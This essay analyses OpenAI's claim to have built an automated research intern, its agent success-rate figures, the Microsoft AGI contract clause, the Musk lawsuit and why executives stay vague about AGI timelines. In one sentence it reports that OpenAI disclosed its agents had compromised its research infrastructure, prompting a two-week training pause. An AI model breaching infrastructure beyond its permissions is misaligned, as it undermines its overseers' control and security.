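The following month, the host of the podcast Unsupervised Learning asked Pachocki how he would know when OpenAI had built its research intern, and what kind of work he would look at. In the episode, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Pachocki replied that he would tell an intern from a full researcher by "the span of time that we would have it work mostly autonomously", or by how specific its instructions had to be. He didn't expect a system that year that could act on an order such as "go solve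 alignment", meaning make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. But he thought a researcher with a particular idea for improving a model, or for running an evaluation differently, should be able to hand it to the system. He thought OpenAI already had most of the pieces for this.

This distinction between the two systems is sensible, and both of its criteria are measurable. But the host had asked how Pachocki would recognise an intern, and he explained only how one differs from a better system. He did not say how many hours an intern must be able to work autonomously or how often it must succeed.

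OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. The declaration came in *Research acceleration*, a post with no named author. OpenAI defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", and said these tasks included some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

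| When | Research intern, due September 2026 | Automated researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Can "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | Carries out larger research projects autonomously |
| March 2026 | Does tasks that would take a person a few days | Several agents that tackle complex scientific problems independently |
| April 2026 | Works out a researcher's specific technical idea | Works autonomously for longer, from less specific instructions |
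| June 2026 | No new wording | AI does "a significant fraction" of research alongside staff |
| September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some of a few days | Works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment |

The September definition kept the "few days" from March, which counts in OpenAI's favour, since dropping it would have made the target easier. "Well-defined" also fits what Pachocki had told the podcast about specific instructions. "Under human direction" is harder to reconcile with his "mostly autonomously". The definition covers an intern who gets a task on Monday and hands in the result on Thursday, but it also covers one whose supervisor corrects the work every half hour, who would not be working mostly autonomously.

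The September definition omits the livestream goal that interns should speed up OpenAI's researchers, though OpenAI discussed that goal elsewhere in the post. The definition also omits the hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

### Heavy use

OpenAI didn't say which measurement showed that it had reached the goal, or what value counted as success. It published figures about its coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs over many steps, and most of those figures measure how much people use the agents.

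By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI based these figures on the prices it charges outside customers, not its own costs. It also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. In total, the agents worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June they had worked fewer hours than the humans.

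An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether the agent solves the problem or spends the day on a dead end. Four agents running side by side for eight hours add up to four agent-workdays. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, a Fortune article, nevertheless described the figure as three days of research "output" for each human day. Jungco (2026) was more careful in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, pointing out that the figure measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

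None of these numbers measures whether a system can do a task that would take a skilled person a few days, since a laboratory could spend $7,000 a day per person on agents that only do small tasks such as fixing typos. The numbers are slightly better evidence for the October 2025 goal of accelerating researchers, because people seldom keep using a tool that slows them down. OpenAI also reported that its experimenters were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but it conceded that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period.

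The most persuasive usage figure is the drop in requests for technical help that researchers posted in one of the main internal channels for it. One team had also stopped holding the sessions where it helped colleagues with their experiments. OpenAI knew of no other human-staffed channel that had picked up the questions, so agents were presumably answering them. Answering a colleague's question is real research support, though it takes only minutes or hours.

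### Success on research tasks

Only one set of figures in the September post tests the definition directly. OpenAI sorted the tasks researchers had given to agents by how long each would have taken a person. It then used an AI agent, which it called an "agentic classifier", to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. From January to July, the success rate generally rose at several levels of difficulty.

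The classifier counted only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. Agents probably do worse on tasks whose results are hard to check, and if so, the published rates are too high. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The classifier might miss those mistakes too.

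A person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that saved four to eight hours of human work. Kahn mistakenly described those hours as the time the agent took. The interventions show that "human direction" often went beyond assigning the task, but they don't refute OpenAI's claim, since people supervise human interns too. To judge the claim, we would need to know whether people gave ordinary supervision, such as telling the agent which dataset to use, or did its work for it, such as finding a bug it had missed for three hours.

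The bigger difficulty is that three working days come to 24 hours, and OpenAI's text included no success rate for tasks longer than those in the four-to-eight-hour group.

Ten weeks later the company published percentages. In its follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated how often agents completed tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
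|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement in seven months is large, though OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). In October, a month after the declaration, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon or a day. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

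In the October figures, the success rate falls by about a quarter from the shorter group of tasks to the longer one, as task length doubles. If it kept falling at that rate, agents working alone would complete about 27% of tasks that take 8 to 16 hours and about 20% of tasks that take 16 to 32 hours, or two to four working days. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, and agents with a person helping them would do better, but about one in five is a reasonable estimate for the tasks in OpenAI's definition. A pass mark would have settled whether that success rate is high enough for a system to count as an intern.

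The choice of test also matters a great deal. In October 2025, Pachocki estimated from contest problems that the models could handle tasks of about five hours. Five months later, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 13% of real research tasks of about that length. Unlike most research tasks, contest problems have a precise question and a definite answer. If OpenAI had chosen contest problems as its test, it could have passed much earlier.

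### Acceleration

OpenAI's evidence in November was better for its original aim of accelerating its researchers. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the Russian outlet iXBT describes a survey in which 101 research staff said what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, alternatively, 30% of its computing power. These are hypothetical choices by employees who build the product, but they are hard to explain if the agents don't help.

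Yet a researcher can work much faster while the field as a whole speeds up only a little, because the tasks that nobody has automated become the bottleneck. OpenAI made this point itself in September. iXBT also reports that OpenAI, using an internal version of a capability index devised by the research group Epoch AI, put the progress of leading models since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year. Epoch AI's own estimate, which goes back to late 2024, is 14 points. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, though some of the gap may come from the different periods and versions of the index. The median researcher's spending on agents, meanwhile, quadrupled between mid-August and October, to $2,400 a day.

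People also still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae, the researchers attributed every core idea they named to a person. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the day of the follow-up. For that model, some researchers who work on the early stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. An intern doesn't need to have such ideas, so whether AI can supply them doesn't show whether OpenAI met its September target, though it will matter more in 2028.

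### Whether this was accountability

Under the scoring used for the register of open statements, OpenAI's target had two of the five parts in October 2025: a capability narrower than AGI and a month. "Plausible" is not a level of commitment, and OpenAI promised nothing if it missed the target. It also set no test or pass mark in advance and appointed no outside judge. When OpenAI announced the result, no outsider with access to the agents' records confirmed it.

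The target's most serious flaw was that it set no required success rate, so OpenAI never had to say whether "can" carry out tasks of a few days meant succeeding once or usually succeeding. If once was enough, a single lucky success would have let OpenAI declare the goal met in March 2026, six months early, when its agents working alone failed at 87% of tasks of four to eight hours. If "can" meant usually succeeding, the October figures suggest that OpenAI had not reached the goal when it announced that it had, at least for agents working alone.

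In OpenAI's defence, it did several things that its competitors have mostly avoided. It set a deadline less than a year away and admitted beforehand that it might miss it. Because the goal was public, journalists could compare the result with it, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quoted Altman's original sentence when it reported the declaration. OpenAI also published figures that weakened its own case, including those on interventions and on the minimal share of agents' output that went into high-level planning. In the same post, it disclosed that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July and that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. After declaring success in September, it published percentages in November that make the declaration look doubtful.

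Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) was more critical, noting that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment, and that its evidence was mostly about spending. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in declaring success. It had launched GPT-6 Astra three days earlier with talk of "the AGI era", and missing a research target that week would have been awkward.

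Gear Live's verdict is right. OpenAI published enough for outsiders to question its declaration but not enough for them to confirm it, and it was never at much risk of failing because it could decide after the deadline what success meant. OpenAI's reporting is still useful, because the November percentages let critics estimate how much the loose definition mattered, rather than only complain that it was loose.

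### What OpenAI would have to write down for March 2028

OpenAI wrote in September that it was making "strong progress" towards an automated researcher by March 2028. That deadline is about sixteen months away, and the company has to specify which target it means before anyone can judge the result.

OpenAI's wording has become weaker since the livestream. In *Built for broad benefit*, a post from June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems working with its own staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* read this as a retreat from full autonomy, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. Altman and Pachocki argue in the post that automating everything would be dangerous, and a company may well have good reasons to want less autonomy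 than it once planned. But it should then withdraw the old target openly, so that nobody later mistakes the easier target for the original.

The June version also leaves "a significant fraction" of research undefined. In August 2026, agents contributed 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays of effort in OpenAI's research organisation, or about 76%. If the phrase means a fraction of working time, OpenAI had met its March 2028 goal before it declared success on the intern. To fix this, OpenAI would have to state the fraction as a number and measure something other than running time, such as the share of finished projects that an AI system carried from question to result.

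Pachocki's two criteria from April would be a good start for the stronger version. OpenAI could commit to a minimum project length, say two months of work for a skilled researcher, and a maximum instruction length, say one page. It would have to state how many times a person may intervene, preferably zero. It should also cap the computing power used, because a system that needs a whole data centre for one project would not automate much research.

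The projects should come from a fixed set that nobody has used to train or tune the system. OpenAI's current success rates depend on what its researchers choose to delegate each month, so the rates can rise even if the agents don't improve. Research has no answer key, and a good project can end in a negative result, so human experts would have to grade the work. They could compare the system's report on each project with one by human researchers, without knowing which was which. The system might pass if they rated its report at least as highly in half of the cases. Half is arbitrary, but OpenAI would have chosen it before seeing the results.

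OpenAI should also attach a probability to the date and update that probability, say, every three months. "Strong progress" could mean a 30% chance of success or a 90% chance. OpenAI should also promise to publish the outcome, whatever it is, by a set day in April 2028, because a company can otherwise announce only its successes.

The judge needs access that OpenAI has so far not given to outsiders, including access to the full record of each attempt. One of the outside assessors it took on in November could do the job, as long as OpenAI can't veto or delay the verdict. Realistic projects would reveal what the company is working on, so the assessor could keep them secret and publish only the scores. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test now. This is a short code computed from the test file, and it would no longer match if anyone changed the file. OpenAI has argued that the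 law should require AI companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement in public, so it would be hard for it to object to the principle. Someone would have to start collecting projects soon, because any that OpenAI finishes in the meantime may end up in the training data of the system under test.

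## Contracts and lawsuits in which AGI had to be defined

OpenAI stood to lose nothing if it missed its research intern target. But for almost seven years, its contracts with Microsoft made a great deal of money depend on whether AGI had arrived, so the two companies had to write down what AGI meant and who would decide.

### The original AGI clause

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft would have no rights to AGI itself, which OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to develop for the benefit of humanity.

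The 36-page contract between Microsoft and OpenAI stayed confidential until the spring of 2026, when it became a trial exhibit. It defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The lawyers had copied the definition from a mission statement into a commercial agreement without filling its gaps.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could also use the threat of a declaration as leverage in negotiations. The decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, most of whose members had left after they fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. In the complaint that opened his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk (2024) argued that the new directors, whom he considered too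 close to Altman and Microsoft, "will have every reason to delay ever making a finding" of AGI.

Both worries were reasonable. OpenAI had a financial interest in whether it had reached AGI, and the definition was loose enough to support either answer. Which answer was more profitable depended on how much OpenAI needed Microsoft. When the board fired Altman, Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion, according to Musk's complaint, so declaring AGI that month could have put the rest at risk. By February 2026, OpenAI was raising $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and it had much less to lose by upsetting Microsoft.

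### The $100 billion test

A later agreement, from 2023, seemed to make the definition firmer. According to a report in The Information, quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, or about $100 billion. The report drew on documents that OpenAI gave investors.

The wording requires only the *ability* to make $100 billion, so a board could perhaps have declared AGI based on a sales projection. Under a stricter reading, the company would first have to make the money, which auditors could check but which would take many years. It isn't clear from the public summary which reading the companies intended.

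Even profits already earned would be poor evidence of AGI, since they depend on revenue and costs. OpenAI might earn $100 billion by putting advertisements in a chatbot no more capable than its existing ones. Or it might build a system that outperforms people at most work and still lose money, because competitors sell equally good systems for little more than the cost of electricity. The threshold also came from the investors' terms. If they had negotiated twice the maximum return, AGI would have required twice the profit for the same technology.

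The test makes more sense as a repayment schedule, under which Microsoft keeps its rights until the early investors can get their money. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* complained that the companies could have tied the partnership to profits without mentioning AGI. It said the clause favoured Microsoft because OpenAI had never made a profit, so the partnership would last "basically forever".

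By then, the clause may have mattered less than its fame suggested. The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, and that a source had told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If both reports were right, OpenAI had almost no chance of earning the $100 billion before 2030, and only the loose reading could have deprived Microsoft of any technology.

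### The expert panel

OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to restructure its for-profit business in October 2025, and the companies rewrote their contract's AGI clause at the same time. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Under the new terms, AGI would end only some of Microsoft's rights. The companies changed the terms again six months later.

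| What Microsoft had | When it would end, October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | 2032, even for models after AGI | 2032 |
| Exclusivity | AGI | Already over |
| Rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or 2030 if earlier | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI | 2030, or when payments reach a cap |

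Under the October terms, OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict. It could have stopped sharing revenue, kept its new research methods to itself and sold access to its models through other cloud companies. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%, so OpenAI would have owed Microsoft $2 billion of every $10 billion it earned before the verdict. Microsoft would have gained from a late verdict for the same reasons.

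The panel would have protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, but not against a late one. Under the published terms, it had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid the attention of regulators, nobody else would have had the power under those terms to call in the panel.

Edwards (2025) reported in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that the companies also didn't disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but didn't say what the definition was. The definition matters because a panel would need people who can measure how well a system does a wide range of jobs to apply the charter's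 definition, but accountants to apply the profit test.

### The end of the clause

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft published the same terms. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, and Willison both concluded that the "until AGI" condition was gone. The companies did not name any member of the panel in their announcements from October to April.

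The change let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company and capped its payments to Microsoft. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, but it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI could no longer stop paying Microsoft by declaring AGI. GeekWire relays a report that the cap is $38 billion. At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue.

The companies had replaced AGI with a year and a sum of money, which anyone with the accounts can check. They said they wanted certainty and flexibility, and OpenAI's wish to work with Amazon probably mattered too. Still, with billions of dollars at stake and excellent lawyers, they had tried a charter definition, a profit threshold and an expert panel before choosing to do without AGI altogether. Their experience is a warning to anyone drafting a law or contract that depends on the term.

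AGI therefore no longer triggers anything in the published terms between OpenAI and Microsoft. The April announcement doesn't mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, but Brockman said in September 2026 that the term no longer had any contractual effect, which would cover those rights too. A year earlier, Microsoft would have had to ask whether his welcome to "the AGI era" was a formal declaration that affected what OpenAI owed.

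OpenAI's deal with Amazon may be an exception. In February, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the investment could depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public. GeekWire then found in Amazon's securities filings that two events would oblige Amazon to invest the remaining $35 billion before the end of 2028. One is a public offering, and the definition of the other is redacted. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the redacted milestone isn't AGI. But it still could be, because a milestone that releases $35 billion wouldn't stop the deal. Brockman's remark would rule out an AGI milestone if he meant all of OpenAI's contracts.

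### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company in a California court in February 2024. He asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, would have fallen outside Microsoft's licence if the court had agreed with him.

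Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and had scored 77% on a sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

This was a weak case under the contract's definition. A lawyer's work includes managing a dispute for months and deciding what to ask a witness, and the bar exam tests little of that. The definition requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The complaint argued only that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", and GPT-4 mainly answered people's prompts. Even the Microsoft researchers had called it incomplete. Musk's own definition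 that year, AI smarter than the smartest human, was much harder to meet. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent".

No court has ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk took the dispute to federal court, where the trial that began in April 2026 was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already rejected his claim that Microsoft unjustly enriched itself at his expense, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that she also made clear she didn't want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI.

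On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The cut-off dates for his three claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The jury found that any harm to Musk came before those dates, so the verdict did not depend on whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was AGI.

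Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, Fortune (2026) reported. If he won, the courts would return to OpenAI's duties as a charity, which they could probably settle without defining AGI.

### What the trial revealed about private timelines

The trial was much more useful as a source of documents. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (U.S. District Court, 2026) required the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. each day, which is how the public got the 2019 contract. Witnesses also had to give figures under oath. Quartz (2026) reported that a Microsoft employee testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI, in which it had invested more than $13 billion.

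The early exhibits contain little about when OpenAI's founders expected AGI. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exhibits released by 1 May, including many private emails and text messages, and mentions none in which anyone gave a year or a probability for AGI. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI that began with nonprofit research until the end of that year, continued with a for-profit company from 2018, and ended with a "government project (when: ??)".

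OpenAI's 2018 terms for investors warned that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", but The Verge's report mentions no estimate of when that world would begin. In the accompanying email, Altman told Musk he might want shares if it turned out OpenAI would build something valuable other than AGI. Altman was privately allowing that OpenAI might not build AGI, much as he publicly allowed for failure with the research intern seven years later.

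Musk gave the firmest number in December 2018, when he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. This was a forecast about competition, and he can argue that it never failed, because OpenAI's resources did change when Microsoft's first billion dollars arrived the following year. Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, made one of the few dated predictions about technology when he suggested in January 2018 that the company could have working self-driving software in two to three years.

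Musk testified that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm that would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This arrangement would also have been triggered by AGI, and "figured out" is even vaguer than the contract's definition.

OpenAI's leaders may still have had private timelines. The lawyers were arguing about who had controlled the company and what its founders had promised each other, and a forecast of AGI for 2030 would have helped neither side. The Verge's list also ends in the first week of testimony. A plaintiff who wanted to obtain forecasts would have to bring a case that depended on them.

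### What contracts and lawsuits can force

An executive can avoid defining AGI in an interview by calling it a fuzzy concept. That is harder in a contract negotiation, because the other company wants to know when it will stop getting paid. The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made OpenAI accept a definition of AGI, someone to decide whether it had been reached, and a consequence if it had, even if each of these was flawed. Few of OpenAI's public statements about AGI have included any of them.

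But the companies wrote the contract for themselves. They kept the definition secret and were free to drop the clause once it became inconvenient. Outsiders who wanted to see the panel at work had no say. The money may also have made the definition worse, since a test of $100 billion in profits is useful to an investor but of little help to anyone else who wants to know what AI can do.

A lawsuit can make such documents public and put executives under oath, but it is slow and needs a plaintiff with a legal claim. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took more than two years. He could bring it because he had been a donor and could afford the lawyers. Because he also owned a competitor, OpenAI could call the suit sabotage. The case made public the contract and hundreds of pages of old emails, but it did not produce a ruling on AGI.

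A contract would be more useful to an investor if it named a narrower capability than AGI. For example, a payment to OpenAI might fall due only when an outside laboratory confirms that the company's agents can complete half of a fixed set of two-day research tasks without help. OpenAI would not receive the money if it missed the target. Amazon's undisclosed milestone could be of this kind, but neither company has an obvious reason to publish it.

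## Why companies give vague answers about timing

Outside a contract, executives don't have to define AGI, so they can be vague about when they expect it. They may be vague because they don't know when AGI will arrive, or because they think the word has no agreed meaning. They may also want to attract investors and staff, hide their plans from rivals, avoid lawsuits, keep from speeding up a race to build AGI, or influence regulation. Executives usually mention the first two reasons, and critics usually suspect the others.

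### Uncertainty and the missing definition

Nobody knows how many obstacles remain on the way to AGI. If a company only needs more computing power, it can estimate a date from its construction schedule. If it needs a new idea, such as how a model can keep learning from experience, it can't estimate a date, because the idea may take a month or twenty years. The uncertainty seems real. The midpoint of Demis Hassabis's range moved by about four years during 2026, and he has better information than almost anyone.

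But a company that is uncertain about timing should still give a range, even if it is wide. In an essay that OpenAI published in September 2026, Jakub Pachocki cited internal results for his "strong expectation that this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable systems, which help to build the next. He gave no date. The word "could" also makes his claim much weaker, because he strongly expects only that this is possible.

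Altman has complained about the word "AGI" for almost two years. In January 2025 he called it "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. At the end of that year he said of AGI, "we never defined that", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. That is wrong about OpenAI, whose charter has defined AGI since 2018. He may have meant that the industry never agreed on a definition, which is true.

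His better argument is that AI improves gradually. According to Information Age, he told a podcast in 2026 that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". If so, the date when AI passes that point doesn't mean much.

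Even when progress is gradual, a company can predict when its systems will reach a given level of capability, even if nothing special happens at that point. OpenAI already has a scale of five levels it could use. In the January 2025 interview, Altman said the company hoped the scale would give "some more specific grounding" than asking whether a system was AGI. OpenAI could give a timeline without using the term AGI by stating a date and a probability for each level. A speaker who does use the term doesn't need the rest of the industry to agree on a definition, as long as he says which one he is using.

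When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I think we're there," but also, "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" (The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026)). His claim made headlines, but because he left the definition of AGI to his audience, anyone who disagreed had nothing definite to refute.

### Investors, rivals and lawyers

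A company that loses money has to attract investors with what it may be able to do later. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AGI talk helped OpenAI raise billions. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. A near but vague date helps a company raise money because it gives investors a reason to invest now without setting a specific deadline that the company could miss.

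The same date can attract staff who want to be present when AGI arrives. OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", according to Goldman. But recruitment can also produce sincere optimism. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them. A laboratory full of such people would announce near dates even without investors, though this doesn't explain why the dates are vague.

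Companies also want to protect their plans. If OpenAI announced that it expected a model to learn continuously by June 2027, its rivals would find out which problem it thought it was about to solve. Pachocki didn't publish the internal results behind his expectation, so some secrecy is involved. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the evidence for a forecast, but a poor reason to withhold the forecast itself, because a rival who hears "40% by the end of 2029" learns nothing about how to build the system. OpenAI has also published dated targets for its research systems, and in September 2026 it argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories.

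Lawyers have a reason to prefer "could" to a firm date. Investors may sue a company that gives them a date and misses it, and US law also limits what a company can say in public before it sells shares. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares, which has probably made their lawyers more cautious. But legal caution doesn't seem to be the only reason for the vagueness, because executives were vague about AGI well before these preparations, and a cautious lawyer is unlikely to have approved "I think we're there".

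### Races and regulators

Predicting that AGI will arrive soon could intensify the race to build it. If OpenAI announced a 70% chance of AGI by 2028, a competitor might cut its safety testing to build it first, and a rival government might order its own laboratories to hurry. An executive who feared this would have a defensible reason to be vague about timing.

Yet some of the executives who warn most about danger are also the most willing to give dates. Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with a warning about the next six to 12 months, and Hassabis shortened his timeline three months after proposing a body that could coordinate a slowdown. They seem to believe that giving near dates makes people prepare. Pachocki better fits the theory that worry about danger keeps executives from giving dates. He wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution" and gave no date, but he didn't say that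 caution was the reason.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, suspects a less respectable motive. He told Goldman that Altman calls AGI an unhelpful term in order to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. He compared this to a cocaine salesman saying it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug. The tactic could work, because legislators can't easily regulate something that the industry says has no meaning. But Tegmark offered no document or witness to support his suspicion.

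A company may also want to shape regulation, and a near date helps it do so. Hassabis has admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to prompt governments to act. In the interview in which he shortened his AGI forecast to two to three years, he also said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to Free Press Journal. The two remarks are consistent if he wants governments to act soon but along the lines he proposes. But a wish to shape regulation could explain almost anything an executive says about timing, since he could give a near date to lobby for rules he wants or give no date to avoid rules he doesn't want.

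### The critics and the reply about false confidence

Hanna and Bender call AGI a "vague signifier" and argue that its definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. They cite Mark Zuckerberg, who said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition", and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said AGI would solve climate change. Such promises are easier to make about a product that nobody has described. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI firms use chatbots as proof that much larger advances are "just around the corner".

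Marcus accepts Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI and criticizes the predicted dates more than the term. A company could therefore satisfy him by keeping to one strict definition and admitting how far away AGI is, whereas Hanna and Bender want people to stop giving credence to the idea of AGI.

Executives can argue that a precise date would be worse than a vague one. Anyone who announces AGI for March 2029 claims knowledge that nobody has, and investors or ministers might make expensive plans around that date.

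The reply is a good objection to giving a single date, but not to giving a range of probabilities. An executive could say, "I give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2050." He would be admitting that his 10% and 90% dates are 23 years apart, so nobody could accuse him of false confidence. A minister could also conclude from this forecast that he should have some plan ready by 2027 but shouldn't bet everything on needing it.

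Stated probabilities show where companies disagree. Suppose one company gives AGI by 2028 a 60% chance and another gives it 15%. Both could truthfully say that AGI "could arrive by 2028", and listeners would think they agreed. If the companies publish their probabilities, outsiders can later score each forecast with a Brier score, where lower is better. If AGI arrives by 2028, the first company scores 0.16 and the second 0.72. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.02.

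The same method works even though AGI has no agreed definition. A speaker might give a 70% chance that AI will match the median adult on most cognitive tasks by 2030, and a 10% chance that it will meet Hassabis's definition by then. If he can't choose between 60% and 70%, he can say so. But he can't reasonably claim to know enough to say "soon" and too little to say whether that means a 20% or an 80% chance.

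### Why listeners can learn only a little from an interested speaker

Even if an executive gives an exact date, investors have to decide whether to believe him, since he gains if they think AGI is near. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn in this situation. Economists call such statements "cheap talk" because the speaker faces no penalty for making them and nobody can verify them.

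In the standard example, a company knows how close AGI is on a scale from 0 (very far) to 1 (already here). An investor doesn't know and considers every value equally likely. She chooses how much to invest, on the same scale, and wants her investment to match the truth. The company would like her to invest a little more than that. If t is the true closeness, a is her investment and b is the company's bias, then

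investor's loss = (a − t)²

company's loss = (a − t − b)²

Exact reports can't work. Suppose a company wants the investor to believe a number 0.1 higher than the true one (b = 0.1), and she believes every number she hears. If the true number were 0.5, the company would claim 0.6. She would learn to subtract 0.1, so it would claim 0.7, and the numbers would soon be useless to her.

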